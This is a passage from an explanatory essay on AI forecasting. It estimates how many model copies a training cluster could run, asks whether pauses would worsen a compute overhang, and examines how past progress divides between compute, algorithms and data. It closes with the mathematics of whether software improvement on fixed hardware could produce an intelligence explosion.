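The need for training also weakens the claim that an early singularity would start slowly. Sandberg assumed that an AI requiring all the computing power its makers could afford would leave little for more copies. But if it was training that required so much, the machines used for it would be free to run copies once training ended.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. Suppose also that the finished model uses 10¹² FLOP for each token, and that one copy handles a million tokens a day. Then

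10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 100 days = 10²⁵ FLOP per day

10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ 10¹² FLOP per token = 10¹³ tokens per day

10¹³ tokens per day ÷ 10⁶ tokens per copy per day = 10⁷ copies

The cluster that trained a model for 100 days could run ten million copies of it the next day, because the training took as much computation as a single copy would use in 2.7 million years.

These inputs are round numbers, but plausible ones. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. By the rule of thumb of 2 operations per parameter, 10¹² FLOP per token corresponds to a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token. A million tokens a day is about 12 per second.

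A true overhang would multiply the number of copies. If the decisive idea came ten years after such a training run became affordable, and computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same money would buy a cluster able to run 320 million copies.

Other estimates also run into the millions. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky used figures based on Bio Anchors: 10³⁰ FLOP to train the first human-level AI and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) started from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. Models tested on AI research tasks used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so they counted that many as one researcher's working day. This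 gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the figure at about 7 million in October 2025, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Its agreement with the estimate from Chan's group counts for less because the two used nearly the same method, which Chan's group borrowed from Epoch. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ operations per second, gives only about 100,000 workers. Moravec's lower estimate for the brain gives about a million.

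All of these calculations leave out several constraints. Chips have to store the model and each copy's working text and move both around, and for long texts the speed of that movement often limits output more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the reading and writing of tokens separately because they make different demands on the hardware. Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's workforce assumed that running models uses only about 5% to 30% of the arithmetic the chips could do. If a cluster used 40% of its arithmetic capacity during training but only 10% when running the copies, the ten million copies would fall to 2.5 million. The developer would also need some of the machines for customers, experiments and the next training run.

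The bigger uncertainty is how much useful work each copy does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predicts that a training cluster will soon be able to run many millions of copies, but adds that the first AI able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

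*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains why this could happen. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable partly by letting them do more computation on each task. If reaching human level takes 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so the ten million copies would do the work of 100,000. The first such systems might even cost more to run than the people they could replace. Ord thinks this would make their arrival less abrupt and give researchers and governments time to examine them. Better software would probably lower the cost, so the delay might be short.

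A large workforce also runs into Sandberg's own bottleneck. If 10,000 researchers cannot do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, it is not obvious that ten million copies can. Speed would help more than numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects clusters of around 2027 to run millions of copies of a powerful AI, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down. Faster thinking does not shorten every experiment, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Ten successive discoveries that each had to wait for a three-month run would take two and a half years, however many copies were working on them.

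Ten million capable researchers would not necessarily appear overnight, either. Developers already run huge numbers of copies of earlier models, so the change from one model to the next is in how much each copy can do. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is much faster than Moore's Law, the pace Sandberg expected an early singularity to follow at first, but it is not a single breakthrough after years of failure. Present-day AI fits neither case very well, because it depends heavily on hardware, as in the gradual case, but can still supply a very large workforce soon after each training run.

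### Whether a pause would change the overhang

If unused hardware makes a breakthrough more dangerous, one response is to reduce the amount of unused hardware. Sandberg considered slowing Moore's Law but doubted that anyone would want to. Nearly everyone who uses a computer benefits from better chips, and the danger would come from a breakthrough that most people did not expect. He also considered speeding up software development, so that AI would arrive before much spare hardware had built up. That seemed hard too, since anyone who knew an easy way would probably have used it already.

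In the example with the $100 million computer, freezing chip technology in the first year would reduce the late breakthrough from 32 copies to one. The freeze would work less well if algorithms kept improving. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before, which can happen even on old chips. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms. The 2003 algorithms would still have given the 43,000-fold gain on 1988 hardware, although they might have been hard to discover on such slow machines.

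Pausing AI development while chipmakers carry on has the opposite problem. A reader of the AI Impacts blog expected that pausing many technologies would create no overhang, because they are limited by research on the technology itself. The reader suggested that AI might instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause work on frontier models. If the compute available for a training run kept growing 5-fold a year through a two-year ban, the first run after the ban could be 25 times as large as the last one before it. Without the ban, developers would have reached that size in smaller steps and could have learned from the models in between.

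But the ban would probably slow the growth in compute too. Bigger budgets have driven much of that growth, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to spend so much, although they would still need chips to serve their customers. If compute only doubled each year, the jump after two years would be 4-fold. Governments could also raise the limit in stages, which would prevent the jump even if the chips were available.

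A delay could also widen a different gap. *Taboo “compute overhang”* distinguishes several meanings of the term, including the difference in intelligence between the first human-level AI and the best design that AI-aided research could soon produce with the same training compute. It argues that this gap would be smaller if AI arrived earlier. A pause that let researchers catch up on safety might therefore also leave more room for a sudden improvement afterwards. Which effect would matter more depends on how they used the time.

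A limit on training also does not restrict the running of copies of models that already exist. Karnofsky considered a world that allows human-level AI to use only a tiny part of its computers, and quoted Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent or break into enough machines could start running copies. The website for the book Keep the Future Human gives an example of a policy that would limit both training, to 10²⁷ FLOP per model, and running, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Even if the second limit applied to all copies of a model together, it would allow about 8.6 million copies of the model in the example above. To keep the workforce below 10,000 copies, the limit would have to be nearly 1,000 times lower, and regulators would have to tighten it further whenever better software reduced the computing power each copy needed.

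## How much of past AI progress came from compute and how much from software

Cotra's forecast missed mainly because she underestimated software progress. This progress is easy to misjudge because better algorithms have no natural unit, unlike compute, which developers can measure by counting the operations in a training run. Researchers therefore estimate how much capability the extra compute should have added and attribute the rest to software, much as economists attribute growth to productivity when it exceeds what they expect from additional workers and machines. The remainder attributed to software is large and very uncertain, and experiments since 2025 suggest that much of it would not have appeared without the extra compute.

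### Two ways to measure software progress

A graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, can show the effect of better software. Models built with one year's software fall on a rising line. On last year's line, for example, a score of 50 might take 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 60 might take 10²⁵. A better training method then shifts the line to the left, so that a score of 50 takes only 10²³ FLOP and a score of 60 takes 10²⁴. The horizontal distance between the lines is the efficiency gain, here 10-fold. The vertical distance is the improvement a laboratory gets from the same compute, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP now reaches a score of 60 instead of 50.

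The simpler way to measure the shift is to pick a score and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how the calculation works. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, with about a tenth of the training compute. A 10-fold saving in 7.5 months is a yearly saving of

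10^(12 ÷ 7.5) = 10^1.6 ≈ 40-fold.

The answer depends heavily on which models are included and which score they must reach. Scher's data implied that the compute needed fell only 2-fold a year for one capability level and 30,000-fold a year for another, because each trend line ran through only a handful of models. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had found the same problem in image recognition. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved about every three weeks.

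This method also measures how fast followers catch up with the leader, which may differ from how fast the best software improves. A follower already knows that the result is possible and can train a small model on the output of the leader's large one.

The alternative is to write an equation that relates capability to compute and date, and fit it to a large collection of models. This uses more of the data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is.

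### From logic puzzles to language models

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early attempt to compare gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware. It covered logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as the hardware gains and mostly came in small steps.

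*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later test of this question, using logic problems. Researchers ran programs from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of software progress had helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress.

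For language models, Ho and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. An established formula relates loss to a model's size and training data:

loss = irreducible loss + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The irreducible loss is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The team assumed that software progress made each parameter and token more useful every year, with the same effect as increasing N and D. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, roughly a 3-fold improvement a year.

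Over the whole period, software progress increased effective compute about 22,000-fold, while the compute used in training grew about ten-million-fold. Software therefore contributed 4.3 factors of ten and compute contributed 7, so compute accounts for 62% of the growth in effective compute.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a serious problem with this kind of estimate. Laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their software is. Suppose one laboratory has excellent software and gets better results with a modest dataset than its rival, which uses an enormous dataset to make up for poor software. In a fit that includes only size and date, extra data will seem to help very little, and the improvement will be attributed to the passage of time.

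There is some evidence that this happened. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but was only about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. On a first pass, Whitfill calculated that the growth rate could be nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, it would fall from 3-fold a year to about 13% a year. The bias could also go the other way if the laboratories with the best software also use the most data, and the two values of β may differ for other reasons. But Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review for Epoch AI.

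### One scale for models of different years

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by building a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. They assumed that

benchmark score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

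where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 88%, and one with a capability of 3.5 scores 99.8%. Beyond that point the benchmark can no longer tell good models apart, but harder ones can.

The team then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as the scores of other models connect those tests. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year.

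A single number hides some differences. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than their index scores predicted and worse on a test with images. But neither dates nor compute go into the index, so researchers can compare it with both. The 2025 team used the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share nearly the same software. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, ln(compute) would have to grow by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 a year, and e^1.77 is about 5.9. By this estimate, better software cut the compute needed for a given capability about 6-fold a year.

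The index also gives a rough split between compute and software, but it is too uncertain to show which contributed more. With compute held fixed, software would have added about 0.3 of the yearly 0.55 points, or slightly more than half. That estimate depends on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give a 4-fold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a 20-fold gain. Across the three generations, software's contribution ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, or from a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

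### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Scher estimated an annual saving in training compute of about 16-fold using the median capability level, and about 60-fold using a weighted average. One reader suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had inflated these estimates, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient software. Without those models the estimates were 16-fold and 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader's other objections are stronger. Newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many do much more computation per answer, so some of the apparent saving in training has moved to inference.

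In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizon is closer to useful work than loss is, but the researchers had to estimate the effect of compute from only two families of models.

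Ho's review for Epoch AI combines the evidence into a best guess of about 10-fold a year for software progress. This includes gains from post-training, the stages of training that come after a model has learned to predict large amounts of text (pretraining). The review also makes a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, and GPT-3, from 2020. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a yearly gain of 2-fold to 5-fold.

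| Estimate | How it measures capability | Yearly efficiency gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
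| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from several studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

A gain of several-fold a year looks likely, but the five measurements are not independent. Ho worked on three of them, and most rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. They also provide little information about post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute it uses.

The higher rates also imply surprisingly large total gains in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year the later model should be nearly a million times as efficient. But the two have fairly similar designs, and Ho found it hard to believe that the differences could explain so large a gain.

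### The search for the missing inventions

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain of 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, made training 17% more efficient. A better way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, and no single change doubled it.

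The combined gain was even smaller. Multiplying the separate results for four components gave a 3.55-fold difference, but putting all four old components back at once made only a 1.33-fold difference. The team compared this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the Model T. Testing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate what each invention contributed.

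They also compared the transformer with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer can compare many tokens at once. At the smallest scale, the modern transformer was only about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM. Generous allowances for other improvements, including better data, raised this to about 76 times, which is still 290 times too small.

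The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20 million for the LSTMs. The two lines on the graph described earlier had different slopes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level. Based on the fitted curves, each 10-fold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The small improvements after 2017 barely changed the slope.

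Gundlach and colleagues found one other change, in how developers divide compute between model size and data, whose benefit grew at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that it was better to increase both about 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's formula to calculate the gain from this change, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice.

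Finally, they extended the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

- the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave 352-fold;
- the rebalancing gave 3.7-fold;
- all the improvements that did not depend on scale gave 2.6-fold.

These factors multiply to about 3,360 before rounding, and the 2024 estimate is only 6.5 times larger. Measured in doublings, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the switch and the rebalancing together account for 88%.

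The total is much less certain than the experimental results. The largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate its fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. In all of these checks, however, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

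### Why the credit cannot be divided exactly

A scale-dependent improvement is a software improvement whose benefit grows with the compute used in training. If such improvements are common, there is no single correct way to divide past progress between compute and software.

Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at a laboratory's present budget, and 100 times as efficient at 100 times that budget. The table shows the laboratory's effective compute, with the old design at the present budget counted as 1.

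| | Old budget | 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1 | 100 |
| New design | 10 | 10,000 |

If the laboratory adopts the new design and then buys more chips, the design raises effective compute 10-fold and the chips raise it another 1,000-fold, so compute accounts for three of the four factors of ten. If it buys the chips first, each step raises effective compute 100-fold and the credit divides equally. The total gain is 10,000-fold in either order. Alone, the design would give a 10-fold gain and the chips a 100-fold gain, which multiply to 1,000-fold. The remaining factor of 10 appears only when the laboratory has both.

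If the new design were 10 times as efficient at every budget, compute would get two-thirds of the credit whether it was counted before or after software. In the formula for effective compute, E = A × C, A would then be a constant, whereas with a scale-dependent improvement it varies with C.

Averaging the two orders, a method known as the Shapley value, gives compute 62.5% of the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu used this method for image recognition and credited algorithms with 25% to 70% of the gains. Although no true split exists, the Shapley value is a fair rule for sharing credit.

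The same problem affects the yearly rates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagined developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger ones until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 10-fold in that time, the usual method would show seven years of software progress, even though nobody improved the software after 2018.

Gundlach's team got a similar result with a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because the team counted the mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain.

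Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the earlier version of the paper to separate the two effects. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. The compute needed for a given loss would then have halved every 13 months instead of every 7. The true difference may be larger, since two other studies found that the gain from a mixture of experts also grows with scale. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

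*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and software quality. If both rise from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000, and the usual method credits software with a 10-fold gain. But if compute had stayed at 10, the better software would not have raised capability at all. Past rates of software progress are therefore a poor guide to how fast software could improve on a fixed stock of chips, which matters for whether software progress could sustain itself.

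### The case for data

Many of the gains credited to algorithms may come from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Millidge thinks the main difference is that Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and two companies that supply such data each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

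Millidge suggested settling the matter by training old and new designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newest came from a far larger part of the web, filtered by software trained to pick out the most useful text. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. Counted in doublings, data supplied about two-thirds of the total.

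This does not contradict Gundlach's result. Patel and Han's oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so they left out the largest change that Gundlach's team found. Gundlach's team trained all their models on the same text and measured loss, so their experiments could not reveal the benefit of better data. One member of the team, replying to readers of Millidge's essay, said that their paper does not show how much data contributed to what models can do.

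Even here, the separate gains do not simply multiply. The newest design and the newest data together gave only about a 15-fold gain, not the 44-fold gain that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would suggest.

The largest of these runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and data may matter less at larger scales. Small models have little spare capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal, while a large model has room to learn from both good and poor text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but harmed large enough ones. Patel and Han also think their figure undervalues new designs, which often matter because they prevent failures that occur in enormous training runs but not in small ones.

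OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes guessed that this 600-fold saving came from 6-fold cheaper hardware, a 5-fold gain from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code that uses the chips more fully, and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, but they show that data could be the largest single factor and still provide less than half of the doublings.

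### The case for compute

Compute may also deserve credit for the software itself, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues built a model on this assumption. Better software gets harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, and the speed of discovery depends on the compute available for experiments. After a while,

growth rate of software efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

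where λ measures how strongly research responds to compute and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the two are equal and experimental compute grows 4-fold a year, software also improves 4-fold a year. If compute growth slows to 2-fold, so does software progress. Someone who split the gains equally would then be giving software credit for something that more compute had caused.

The historical evidence fits this model without proving it. Both OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates until 2025, but so did the number of researchers. In two families of models with fixed software, time horizons rose with training compute about as the model predicts. This is evidence that compute improves models, but it does not test whether compute also drives the discovery of better software. In a version of the model that also includes researchers' labour, halving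 the growth of compute still slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

Some gains from data are also partly gains from compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an example in Epoch AI's review, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using 3% of its training compute. This is usually counted as a more than 30-fold saving, because the compute that went into the larger model is left out.

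The figures from Gundlach and colleagues also allow a rough comparison of progress without new software and progress without more compute. If developers had kept the software of 2012, they would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match the models of 2023. Training compute was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so this would have delayed them by just under six years. If they had instead kept training runs at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new software would have been equivalent to only about 20 times as much compute, and they would have gone without nearly all of the ten-million-fold growth in actual compute. By this comparison compute mattered much more, although the result depends on the long extrapolation and leaves out post-training and most of the benefit of better data.

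The newest evidence points to a smaller role for compute. Ho points out that models improved considerably in the year before his 2026 review, although training compute grew little. He thinks better data probably explains the improvement. But developers also use compute to run experiments, generate artificial data and let models work longer on each answer, and none of that counts as training compute in most of these estimates.

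## When software improvement could sustain itself

A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by software progress alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. It could sustain itself because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can look for further improvements. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress.

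In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show how software progress could either speed up or slow down. They imagine AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the available chips can run only one researcher, which takes two months to write the two papers needed to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time.

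If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. In this toy model, progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The condition for an explosion

Most models of the process build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. For AI software it can take this form:

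g = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, L is research effort (such as the number of researchers) and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the speed by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once the software is four times as efficient.

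When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. So L = cA, where c is a constant, and the equation becomes

g = k × (cA)^λ × A^(−β) = kc^λ × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to software research. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

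Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.7, r is 1.4 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long.

| Gain in software efficiency | Months needed if r = 1.4 | Months needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 34.8 | 83.6 |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 43.5 | 250.8 |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 45.6 | 585.2 |
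| Infinite | 46.4 | Never |

Software improvement that slows over time can still be fast at first. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient within ten months.

### Why a real system would stop short of infinity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress. The equation may describe part of an explosion well, but it must eventually fail, partly because there must be a limit to what any program can do on a given set of chips. For example, no algorithm will make a pocket calculator think like an expert. As software approaches the limit, r has to fall, and at the limit it is zero.

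Another reason is that building and testing each new system takes time, just as manufacturing chips did in the speed explosion. Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes the generation time. Infinitely many trips can fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. In the example with r at 1.4, doublings take less than a month from about the 39th month onwards. If building and testing a new system always takes at least a month, and each system is twice as efficient as the last, software efficiency would then double monthly, which is still a 4,096-fold gain every year.

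Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. The equation above makes the growth rate proportional to a power of A. Suppose it were proportional to the logarithm of A, and A started at 10. A would be about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it would always be finite. So r above 1 produces a mathematical singularity only under a particular assumption about the curve's shape, and the historical data are too rough to confirm that shape.

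### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet observe AI researchers working alone on fixed hardware, so the estimates come from the human record. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then g has been constant. That is possible only if the extra effort has exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas:

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

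For example, if research effort doubles every 14 months and software efficiency doubles every 10 months, r is 1.4, so each doubling of effort comes with 1.4 doublings of efficiency.

Eth and Davidson relied mostly on work at Epoch AI, where researchers measured effort by the number of people publishing in a field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists further estimates, including one for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

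| Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 | – |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming, a planning method | 1.1 | – |

Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They warn readers not to put much weight on this estimate.

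Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges for image recognition and chess include values both above and below 1. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow count leaves out contributors in neighbouring fields, which distorts r if their numbers grow at a different rate.

A harder problem is that most of these studies, those of image recognition and language models, measured the compute needed to *train* an AI, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute needed to *run* one. A laboratory can use better training methods to build a more capable AI instead of one that needs less compute, and nobody knows how many extra copies a given gain in capability is worth, though it might be a great many. Tadepalli observes that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students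 could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could do that, an AI with Radford's ability would be worth more than any number of copies of an AI with a first-year student's ability.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was between 1 and 4, after allowing for gains in capability and for improvements developers make after pretraining. They lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing.

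Knowing r exactly would not be enough to predict how fast an explosion would go. Chan and colleagues averaged three of Ho and Whitfill's estimates and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is again about 1.4. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, compared with about 42 months in the earlier example. Most of the difference comes from λ − β, which is 0.39 here and 0.2 in the earlier example.

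A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them must be duplicating work. Tadepalli and Ord both assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion holds, but the dates depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

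### How much progress could fit into a year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the size of such an explosion. They started with an AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They then simulated software progress, assuming no new chips and no pauses for people to check the work.

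The workforce in this scenario is 900 times as large as before, but the estimated initial speed-up in software progress is only 2 to 32 times, with a central guess of 8. The speed-up is smaller because AI copies would duplicate one another's work and experiments would still need compute. The evidence included a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall AI progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times.

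For r they began with Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with fresh easy ideas to find | 1.7 |
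| People and weaker AIs use up many easy ideas first | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden allowed for values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, which put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. The first adjustment, which doubles r, is probably the most important step. It comes from small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without it, the remaining steps would bring r to 0.6, and software progress would slow from the start. They separately estimated r from running costs alone and got 1 to 2, but they did not apply the later reductions to that estimate.

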